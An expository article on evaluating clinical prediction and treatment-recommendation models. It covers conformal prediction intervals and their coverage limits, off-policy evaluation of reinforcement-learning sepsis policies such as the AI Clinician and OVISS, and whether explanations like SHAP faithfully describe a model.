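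Outside trials, the groups also have to be adjusted for confounding. *Evaluating Treatment Benefit Predictors using Observational Data* (2024) adjusts estimated treatment effects for the confounders, then averages them over patients with the same predicted benefit.

### Split conformal prediction

Calibration concerns probabilities. For a measurement such as blood pressure, developers can state a range instead, and its coverage is the share of patients whose true value falls inside. Conformal prediction uses held-out patients to set the width of the range. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

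1. Train any prediction model on one part of the records.
2. For each of n held-out patients, calculate the error, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a target coverage of 1 − α, calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round up to a whole number k, and take the kth smallest error.
5. Give each new patient the interval: prediction ± that error.

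With 19 held-out patients and a 90% target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose all 19 took drug A and the three largest prediction errors were 9, 10 and 12 mmHg. The 18th smallest error is 10 mmHg, so a new patient with a predicted blood pressure of 130 mmHg gets an interval from 120 to 140 mmHg.

The 18 comes from counting the new patient as a twentieth. If this patient resembles the other 19, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 errors. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of having a rank of 18 or lower, which makes it no larger than the 18th smallest held-out error. Taking 90% of 19 and rounding down would give the 17th error, which covers only 85%. For 95% coverage, k is 19, so the half-width is the largest error, 12 mmHg. With fewer than nine held-out patients, k exceeds n at a 90% target, and the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

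This argument holds even for a poor model, whose large errors produce wide intervals that still contain the true value in 90% of cases. It assumes that the new patient and the held-out patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 20 patients would have been equally likely.

The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of held-out patients. A set that happens to have small errors gives intervals that are too narrow for later patients. The coverage a hospital gets typically differs from 90% by 6 or 7 percentage points with 19 held-out patients, and by about one point with 1,000.

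For a yes-or-no outcome, the method gives a set of possible outcomes. If 14% of patients like the example patient have a bad outcome on B, a set containing only "no bad outcome" is right for 86% of them. To cover 90% of these patients, the set must contain both outcomes. The clinician learns nothing from that set, so a calibrated risk of 14% would be more useful.

### Average coverage and subgroups

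Ninety per cent coverage doesn't mean 90% for every kind of patient. If an interval contains the true value for 95% of patients in four-fifths of the population and for 70% in the rest, its average coverage is still on target:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The poorly covered fifth may well be the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict, because intervals of the same width for every patient are too narrow for them and wider than necessary for everyone else. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) reports simulations in which one method with a 90% target covered 94.5% of individual treatment effects on average but only 62.3% in the worst-covered tenth of patients.

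A guarantee for each exact combination of characteristics would solve this, but mathematicians have shown that it is impossible without further assumptions, unless the intervals are uselessly wide. When the characteristics include exact age, weight and kidney function, no held-out patient is identical to the new one. The interval's width must therefore be based on patients who only resemble the new one, and without assumptions, the prediction errors for those patients could differ from the new patient's by any amount.

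As a compromise, developers can run the algorithm separately in groups chosen in advance, such as patients with and without kidney disease. Each group then has 90% coverage, but needs its own held-out patients. Another compromise is to vary the interval's width by patient. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, start with a model that estimates a low and a high plausible value for each patient, then use held-out patients to widen or narrow that range. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average, but hard-to-predict patients can get wider intervals.

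Delbianco and Tohmé give more weight to held-out patients who resemble the new one, especially in characteristics that seem to alter the treatment effect. Coverage in the worst tenth rose to 98%, compared with 58% to 87% for methods without this weighting, and the intervals were about as long. But 4.7% of patients got an infinitely wide interval because too few held-out patients resembled them. The guarantee is exact for someone drawn at random from the patient's neighbourhood, but weaker for the patient by an amount that depends on how much the errors vary within the neighbourhood. On a benchmark about a programme for infants, where there were few similar cases, the method fell back to ordinary conformal prediction.

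### A different hospital or a change in practice

These guarantees also depend on new patients coming from the same population as the held-out ones. Suppose the poorly covered fifth in the example are people over 75, and the software moves to a hospital where that age group makes up three-fifths of patients. If nothing else changes, average coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, but the software still displays 90%.

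Calibration can fail in the same way. In the smoking example, the 20% risk on A was correct because half the patients smoked. If 80% smoked, 23.6% would do badly on A.

If only the mix of patients has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Lei and Candès weight each held-out patient by the share of such patients in the new population divided by their share in the old one. Here, each patient over 75 would count as 3 (60% ÷ 20%) and each younger patient as 0.5 (40% ÷ 80%). The algorithm then goes up the sorted errors until it has covered 90% of the total weight, including the new patient's. The guarantee on average coverage holds exactly if the weights are known and approximately if they are estimated. If the new hospital treats a kind of patient absent from the old records, the interval becomes infinitely wide, correctly reflecting the lack of data on such patients.

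Reweighting can't help if the same kind of patient now has different outcomes on the same drug. This could happen if the new hospital measures blood pressure with a cuff that reads 5 mmHg higher, or if it adds a dietary programme. The old errors are then a poor guide to the new ones, so the developers need held-out patients from the new setting. Introducing the recommender can also make a prediction "under current care", in van Geloven and colleagues' phrase, less accurate, because clinicians may treat patients differently in response.

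### Extending the intervals to treatment effects

Conformal prediction needs errors from held-out patients, but no patient's treatment effect can be observed and compared with the prediction. Lei and Candès therefore start with an interval for each potential outcome.

The patients who took drug A may differ from patients in general, which is the same problem as moving to a different hospital. The weights now depend on each patient's probability of receiving A, so a patient with a 25% chance counts four times and one with a 50% chance counts twice. In a randomised trial in which everyone takes the assigned drug, these probabilities are known and the coverage guarantee holds exactly. With ordinary records, coverage is approximately right if the developers estimate either the treatment probabilities or the spread of outcomes well, but the guarantee fails if there is hidden confounding.

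Suppose the 95% intervals for a patient's blood pressure are 130 ± 12 on A and 124 ± 12 on B, or 118 to 142 and 112 to 136. The difference, B minus A, is lowest if B gives 112 and A would have given 142, and highest if B gives 136 and A would have given 118:

112 − 142 = −30 and 136 − 118 = +18, so the interval is −6 ± 24

Each of the two intervals misses in at most 5% of cases, so at least one misses in at most 10% of cases. The combined interval therefore has at least 90% coverage.

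Lei and Candès also describe a nested method that can give shorter intervals. Suppose a past patient took A and had a blood pressure of 128. Only the outcome on B is missing, so an interval of 112 to 136 for B puts that patient's effect between −16 and +8, a half-width of 12 instead of 24. The method builds such an interval for many past patients, then trains a model to predict the intervals for new ones. In their experiments, the simpler version reached its target with much shorter intervals, but it has no formal guarantee. Adding a second conformal step restores the guarantee.

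Intervals from other methods may cover far fewer individual effects than their stated percentage. Lei and Candès simulated 1,000 patients with 10 or 100 characteristics and set a 95% coverage target. The causal forest's intervals are for average effects, so their low coverage of individual effects is unsurprising, but they also covered the average effects poorly. BART's intervals had good coverage when outcomes were equally variable for all patients, but fell short when variability differed between patients. Coverage of the conformal intervals stayed close to 95% throughout. The task was easier than a real comparison of two drugs because the researchers fixed the untreated outcome at zero.

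### Newer methods for individual effects

*Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan, 2023) builds the interval directly around the effect. It replaces the missing effect with a pseudo-outcome, a number that can be calculated for every patient and equals the effect on average. Suppose a trial assigns drugs A and B with equal probability, and a patient's predicted blood pressure is 130 on A and 124 on B. The patient takes B and has a blood pressure of 120. One common formula starts with the predicted difference of −6 and adds the prediction error of −4 divided by the 50% chance of receiving B, which gives −14.

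The method relies on pseudo-outcomes being noisy. Its average coverage is valid if errors measured against pseudo-outcomes tend to be larger than errors measured against the true effects. In Delbianco and Tohmé's simulations, its coverage was 94.5% on average but 62.3% in the worst tenth. The weighted intervals of Lei and Candès had coverage of 87.3% on average and 57.9% in the worst tenth.

*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) lists further variants, including some for continuous doses and for hidden confounding. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (2025) covers treatment that involves several decisions.

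### Why valid intervals so often include no benefit

The interval of −30 to +18 includes zero, so it is compatible with B doing nothing for this patient or even raising their blood pressure. When each drug's interval has a half-width of 12 mmHg, the simple method can exclude zero only if the predicted difference exceeds 24 mmHg, four times the difference in this example. Outcome uncertainty keeps the intervals wide no matter how many records there are.

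The simple method also allows for the worst combination, in which a patient does unusually well on one drug and would have done unusually badly on the other. But if a patient's blood pressure is higher than predicted on drug A, it would probably also be higher than predicted on drug B. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) narrows the interval by assuming a value for the link between the two potential outcomes.

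If both outcomes follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, the 90% interval in the example shrinks to about −6 ± 14, which still includes zero. If the correlation between them is 0.9, the interval is about −6 ± 4.5, which excludes zero. Records in which each patient took only one drug can't show which correlation is right. *Conformal Convolution and Monte Carlo Meta-learners for Predictive Inference* (2024) reports that assumptions about the noise in the two potential outcomes can greatly affect coverage.

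With yes-or-no outcomes, zero is even harder to exclude from an interval for the treatment effect. If 20 of 100 patients would do badly on drug A and 14 on drug B, the choice makes no difference to at least 66 of them and perhaps as many as 94. Any interval that covers the effect for 90% of these patients must therefore include zero.

The average effect among similar patients might be −6 mmHg, with a range from −7 to −5, even though the range for one person runs from −30 to +18. The wide range for one person isn't evidence against drug B. A display that gives only one of these ranges should make clear whether the range is for the average or the individual.

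### What SAFER controls

A statistical guarantee may also concern something other than the patient's outcome, as in *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a system for sepsis treatment. It was trained on intensive care patients from two public databases, MIMIC-III (3,118 survivors and 427 deaths) and MIMIC-IV (19,450 survivors and 3,786 deaths). It uses measurements and clinical notes to predict the treatment for the next time step, from 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The system is trained to imitate clinicians, with the treatment they actually gave counted as the correct answer.

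Shen and colleagues treat survivors' prescriptions as reliable examples. When a patient died, the treatment may have been wrong, or it may have been right but not enough, so they regard those prescriptions as uncertain. They train one network on everyone and a second on survivors only, then measure how far the two disagree about each patient:

κ = sum over the 25 treatments of p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to a treatment. If the networks agree completely, κ is 0. A further round of training gives less weight to patients with a high κ. This keeps some information from patients who died, but survival is a crude measure of whether a prescription was right.

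The conformal step selects the patients for whom the system will make a recommendation. The researchers choose a threshold c and train a simple regression to predict κ. Each new patient gets a p-value, which is low if few held-out patients had both a true κ of at least c and a predicted κ as low as the new patient's. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of handling many tests at once, then determines how many patients to accept. With ten new patients and a 10% error target, it finds the largest r for which the rth smallest p-value is at most r%, and accepts the r patients with the smallest p-values.

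The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of accepted patients whose true κ is c or more. The guarantee therefore covers only disagreement between two networks, not patient benefit or agreement with past prescriptions. Both networks could confidently agree on a harmful dose, so the theorem doesn't establish the paper's claim that clinicians can trust the share of incorrect recommendations to stay within the limit. The guarantee also seems unnecessary, because both networks can process a new patient's record, so the software could calculate κ directly and compare it with c.

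In the experiments, the false discovery rate stayed within its target. But with the strictest threshold, the system accepted almost none of the eligible patients until the researchers allowed an error rate of 70%.

SAFER reproduced prescriptions well. For patients who survived, its top three suggestions included the treatment actually given in 85% of cases in MIMIC-III and 87% in MIMIC-IV, compared with 83% for the best competing method in each dataset. A version trained only on survivors reached 83% and 85%, so also training on patients who died helped a little.

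The paper also reports a "decrease" in mortality of 0.39 in MIMIC-III and 0.46 in MIMIC-IV, defined as the difference between estimated mortality on the recommended treatments and observed mortality. These can't be falls of 39 and 46 percentage points, because only about 12% and 16% of the patients died. They may be relative reductions, but the paper doesn't say so. The mortality estimates come from another network trained to predict death from the records, and they assume no hidden confounding.

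## Advice on a sequence of doses learned from past records

Shen and colleagues trained SAFER to copy what clinicians prescribed. Other developers use reinforcement learning to search the same kind of records for a policy that would have kept more patients alive. In reinforcement learning, a program normally learns by trial and error, taking an action, receiving a score and adjusting its next choice. Nobody would let a program experiment on patients with sepsis, so it has to learn from what clinicians did and what happened next. It may then recommend a sequence of doses that few or no patients ever received, and the developers have to estimate how patients would have fared on it.

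### How the AI Clinician values a dose

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional approach is to give fluids until they stop helping, then add vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Doctors disagree about how to balance the two.

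The developers took 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each record into 4-hour steps. An algorithm sorted the steps into 750 clusters using 48 variables, including age, heart rate and blood tests. Each cluster is a state, which summarizes the patient's condition during a step. An action is the treatment given during a step, one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The developers counted how often each action led from one state to another. If 200 patients in one state received the same action and 30 of them moved to state 517, the probability of that move is 15%.

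The reward is the number that the algorithm maximises. Here it is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The value of an action is the average reward to expect after taking it, provided that later treatment follows the policy:

value of action a in state s = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [reward on reaching s′ + 0.99 × value of s′]

The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 70 for 80% of patients and to a state worth 20 for the rest. Its value is 0.99 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) = 59.4. A second action leads to the state worth 70 for 90% of patients, but the other 10% die. Its value is 0.99 × 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 100 = 52.4, so the algorithm ranks the first action higher.

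These values depend on the later doses, which are themselves chosen using the values. The algorithm therefore starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every action, switches each state to its best action and repeats until the policy stops changing. This leaves one recommended action for each state. On average, the policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

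### Estimating survival under a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of clinicians' patients to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The AI Clinician's developers used importance weighting, which counts patients more heavily if their treatment happened to agree with the policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all the steps:

w = product of (probability that the policy gives the recorded treatment ÷ probability that clinicians give it)

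The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, Σ(w × reward) ÷ Σw.

Suppose a policy always gives its recommended action, and clinicians chose that action half the time at each of 10 steps. A patient who received it every time has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a patient who missed it even once has a weight of zero. Of 10,000 patients, about 10 would match the policy at every step. If two of those 10 died, the estimated mortality would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. One more death would raise the estimate to 30%. A 72-hour record has 18 steps, and at that length only about one in 26 databases of this size would contain even one full match.

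To avoid discarding so many patients, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy gives its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This recovers little information. In the example, about 98 patients' treatment departed from the policy exactly once. If the other actions are equally likely, those 98 patients together count for about as much as one patient whose treatment matched it throughout.

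Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is each patient's weight. Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, it falls to 1.2. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that one sepsis policy had an effective sample size of a few dozen in a cohort of 3,855 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

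The AI Clinician's results appear to be an example of this. In the second database, the median estimated value was 56.9 for clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the policy. Under the published formula, a survivor with an 18-step record contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, and one with 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, contributes 87.8. A value of 84.5 therefore implies that between none and about 2% of patients would die. Actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. Better dosing of fluids and vasopressors seems unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths, and it is more likely that a small number of survivors dominated the estimate.

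Doubly robust methods use a model to predict how each patient would fare under the policy, and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. Their performance still depends on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares four estimators on sepsis data, two of them doubly robust, and concludes that all four are unreliable for this problem.

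### The dispute over the AI Clinician's advantage

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the original paper. The developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. Jeter and colleagues argue that the evaluation lets a policy avoid being judged on difficult cases. When very sick patients die despite good treatment, their deaths count against the clinicians. But the evaluation gives those patients almost no weight when it scores a policy that recommends a different treatment, so their deaths barely affect that policy's score.

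The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest patients. Their own policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians do, so its score can't come from leaving patients untreated.

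That answers the charge of undertreatment, but it also means that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. In theory, the weights should prevent this, because a very sick patient who went untreated would count for many others. But if clinicians treat all such patients, the records contain no untreated ones to weight. This is the overlap problem again, and it could make other policies look better than they are in ways that are harder to notice.

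Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system. In one patient, their version recommended no treatment while blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours. Komorowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that a single patient is weak evidence.

The original paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones. As Jeter and colleagues point out, sicker patients may have needed doses further from the recommendation. The comparison was also weak because, as the developers' reply shows, they had averaged the differences over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

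To defend the underlying model, the developers simulated 2.5 million patient histories under clinicians' usual treatment. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the records. The close match is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but the dispute is about doses that differ from ordinary care.

Confounding could distort the values too. In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, early fluids appear harmful because severely ill patients receive them sooner. The error can build up over a sequence of doses, because clinicians choose each dose in response to the results of the last one. A state in the AI Clinician describes only the current four hours, so two patients with the same blood pressure can share a state even if one is recovering and the other is deteriorating.

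### Coarse time steps and the choice of reward

Blood pressure can fall and recover within four hours. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose pressure plummets and who improves after receiving a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise between the available data and the need to follow rapid changes.

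*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in the same patients. Sun and Tang matched each summary with the treatment in the next step, which avoids the mix-up that Jeter and colleagues describe. Policies with one-hour or two-hour steps did best overall when the estimate of clinicians' behaviour stayed fixed during training, but the ranking changed under another training method.

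However, shorter steps make the evaluation harder. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, and the policy's dose may differ from the clinician's at every extra step. Sun and Tang capped the weights to limit the resulting noise, but a cap introduces bias. Their comparison of step sizes therefore relies on the kind of estimate that has caused problems elsewhere.

The choice of reward is just as disputed. Jeter and colleagues object that a reward based only on survival ignores blood pressure, which these drugs are meant to correct. The developers reply that trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival. Gottesman and colleagues similarly warn that a system rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target might give harmful amounts of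 vasopressor.

The developers have the better argument about the final goal, since patients care about survival. However, a single reward at the end of a long stay makes it hard to tell which of many doses mattered. Adding short-term rewards gives the algorithm more to learn from, but someone must then decide how much a change in blood pressure should count relative to a death.

### Keeping the policy close to clinical practice

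An algorithm that picks the dose with the highest recorded survival rate is dangerous when some doses are rare, because a rare dose can look best by chance. Suppose only five patients in a given clinical state received a particular dose, and the true survival rate on it is 80%. There is a 33% chance that all five survived, which would make the dose look perfect. If there are ten such doses, there is a 98% chance that at least one looks perfect, and the algorithm will choose it.

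The simplest protection is to forbid rare actions. Komorowski and colleagues excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the training data. In their reply to Jeter, they report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They present this as evidence of safety, and it does show that most recommendations had some precedent. But 5% is barely above the 4% expected if clinicians picked among the 25 actions at random, and in the other 237 states they chose the recommended action 5% of the time or less. If an action has a 5% chance at each step, only one patient in 8,000 would receive it three times in a row.

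Sun and Tang used a stricter and more flexible version called batch-constrained Q-learning. It estimates the probability that clinicians would choose each action for a given patient and removes actions whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a dose that clinicians give to 3% of similar patients cannot be recommended, however well those patients did. A related approach shows clinicians several actions of similar value and lets them choose.

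During training, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that are uncommon in the records. It can still recommend a rare dose, but that dose needs much better results than a common one would. A setting called α controls the size of the penalty.

Neither approach guarantees a usable evaluation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applies conservative Q-learning to drugs that prevent clots after stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For one policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, compared with the 10% that the researchers cite as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. The largest weight for a single patient was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

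In one study of a dosing policy learned from past records, two methods of estimating the policy's value differed by 0.055 when the weights were capped, well above the study's limit of 0.02. The difference fell to 0.007 after the reward was adjusted for confounding. But both methods use the same records, so hidden confounding could bias both estimates in a similar way.

Developers can also choose a policy by its lower confidence bound instead of its average estimate. They would then choose a policy with an estimated value of 70 and a lower bound of 60 over one with an estimate of 80 and a lower bound of 30. Komorowski and colleagues chose, from their 500 models, the one with the highest 95% lower bound. They calculated the bounds by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the same set of patients.

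Bootstrapping can't reveal outcomes that are missing from the sample. If only ten patients matched a policy and all survived, every bootstrap sample drawn from them will also show 100% survival, although an exact 95% confidence interval would extend down to 69%. The developers acknowledge in the original paper that their intervals may be biased. The result also depended on how they modelled clinicians' behaviour. The policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of 500 versions of that model.

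All these restrictions limit what the software can discover. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because the effective sample is larger when a policy is close to what clinicians already do.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A more recent project examined the narrower question of when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Patients usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, if blood pressure stays low. Guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, but the best time remains uncertain, according to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

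*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy called OVISS, trained on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy recommends starting vasopressin or waiting. Its reward combines hospital mortality with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Because there are two possible actions instead of 25, the policy's recommendations can differ from clinicians' decisions in fewer ways.

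They then tested it on three other datasets, with 10,217 patients from 227 American hospitals:

| | Clinicians | OVISS policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |

The policy would thus change treatment for more than half of these patients. Even when the policy recommended vasopressin and clinicians started it at some point, they did so in the recommended hour for only 338 of 2,362 patients.

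Using importance weighting, the policy's estimated advantage was 31 points on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so that sample couldn't show whether the policy was better or worse.

In a separate analysis adjusted for recorded confounders, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, including one to start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse than clinicians' usual treatment. The researchers also tested their method on an outcome that treatment should not affect, whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks, and found no clear association.

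The advantage was no longer statistically significant after some changes to the model, such as using two-hour steps or giving each part of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. When the researchers added characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit in one dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the interval just included 1, or no effect. None of these changes reverses the finding, but it is worrying that the result depends on the length of the steps, because a doctor has no clinical reason to prefer one hour to two.

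Hidden confounding is a larger concern. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it made agreement with the policy 1.46 times as likely and divided the risk of death by 1.46. By the same formula, 1.27 would be enough to bring the upper end of the interval to no effect. The records lacked the source of the infection and the time taken to control it, either of which could plausibly matter that much. The researchers also suggest that early vasopressin may indicate closer monitoring, which could itself save lives.

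*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected and advises caution. The gap between OVISS and the trials is smaller than it looks, because OVISS reports an odds ratio, which exaggerates the effect when deaths are common. The E-value of 1.46 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is inside the trials' interval. The trials also tested whether vasopressin helps, whereas OVISS is mostly about when to start it.

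### Prospective testing

In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had prospectively evaluated the AI Clinician in a clinical setting. Later that year, its developers described a prospective evaluation as "ongoing" in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Both papers report experiments in which doctors saw the system's advice on past cases, so the advice couldn't affect any patient's treatment. In 2019, the developers had written that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

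Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test OVISS prospectively either, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better at these decisions than clinicians. The researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

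*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, of when to start vasopressin. Each hospital alternates between starting it when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until they reach 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the general direction of the OVISS advice, but it would not show that an hourly recommendation for each patient is better than a fixed threshold that a doctor can remember.

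## What explanations say and whether they describe the model

A doctor who starts vasopressin at a fixed threshold knows why, but a policy learned from thousands of records doesn't come with reasons for its recommendations. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is information meant to show why the model produced a particular output. It might be a chart of the characteristics that raised a patient's predicted risk, a few similar past patients, or the model itself if it is short enough to read.

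### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the reader. Doctors can judge plausibility from their medical knowledge, but they usually can't judge faithfulness, because that requires experiments on the model.

Suppose a recommender suggests a vasopressor for a patient with sepsis and gives "lactate" as the main reason. The model uses the number of lactate tests in the past six hours, not the lactate level, but the display combines both under one label. The doctor takes the label to mean high lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and finds the explanation convincing. Because doctors order more tests when they are worried, the recommendation partly reflects the worries of the doctor's own colleagues. In a hospital that tests everyone every two hours, the model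 would recommend vasopressors to patients who don't need them, and the explanation would look just as convincing.

A developer could detect this by changing the lactate level in the record from 5 to 1 mmol/L while keeping the number of tests the same. If the recommendation does not change, the lactate level was not the reason for it. Asking doctors whether the explanation makes sense would not reveal the problem.

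*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. Nineteen intensive care doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis and saw dosing advice with four explanations, all based on real ones. The researchers had made up the advice without an AI system, and they showed the same explanations for a patient whether the suggested dose was safe or dangerous. The explanations could not be faithful, since there was no model to describe, yet the doctors rated their usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average. Developers therefore can't use such ratings to measure faithfulness.

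Presentation also affects how convincing an explanation is. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested two explanation methods on members of the public and medical students. They used QCancer, a model that predicts cancer risk but does not recommend treatment. Participants said they understood and trusted one method more, but when the researchers accounted for format, that method clearly did better only when it was shown as text and the other as a chart. Much of the preference seems to have been for text over charts.

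A faithful explanation can also be implausible, which may make it especially useful. A doctor would be puzzled to read that asthma had lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk, and might ask how the hospital had treated earlier patients with asthma. Developers who choose the explanations doctors like best could lose that warning.

### Dividing a risk among the patient's characteristics

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the patient's recorded characteristics. One of the best-known methods, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the characteristics are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's predicted risk and that of a reference patient.

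Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of death to a reference patient who is younger and has normal lactate. The risk is 16% with high lactate alone, 14% with advanced age alone and 24% with both. An older patient with high lactate is therefore 14 points above the reference. The amount due to each characteristic depends on which one the calculation adds first, so the Shapley value is the average over both orders:

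| Order | Points for lactate | Points for age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| Age first | 24 − 14 = 10 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 6 |

The two values always add up to the full difference, here 14 points. High lactate alone adds 6 points and age alone adds 4. The remaining 4 points appear only when the patient has both, and the method splits them equally.

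With more characteristics, the formula is the same:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here f is the model's output and S is the set of characteristics added before i. A model with 15 inputs, such as QCancer, has over a trillion possible orders, but the software needs to run the model on only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. For models with more inputs, it usually estimates the average from a sample.

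### Why a high risk may be no reason to choose the drug

Suppose drug B lowers the risk by 6 percentage points in patients with normal kidney function, whatever their age and lactate, and does nothing for anyone else. Kidney function does not affect the risk on drug A. The older patient with high lactate has normal kidney function, so the risk is 24% on A and 18% on B. The table compares this patient with a younger reference patient who has normal lactate and poor kidney function.

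| Output | Reference patient | This patient | Lactate | Age | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on A | 10% | 24% | +8 | +6 | 0 |
| Risk on B | 10% | 18% | +8 | +6 | −6 |
| Benefit of B | 0 points | 6 points | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Lactate and age explain the risk on A, but the recommendation depends entirely on kidney function. If the software shows only the attributions for risk on A, a clinician might conclude that B is meant for older patients with high lactate. The clinician would also have no reason to repeat a doubtful kidney test.

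Developers can avoid this by explaining the predicted benefit. If they have a separate outcome model for each drug, they can subtract the Shapley values for B from those for A, as in the table, provided both sets use the same reference patient.

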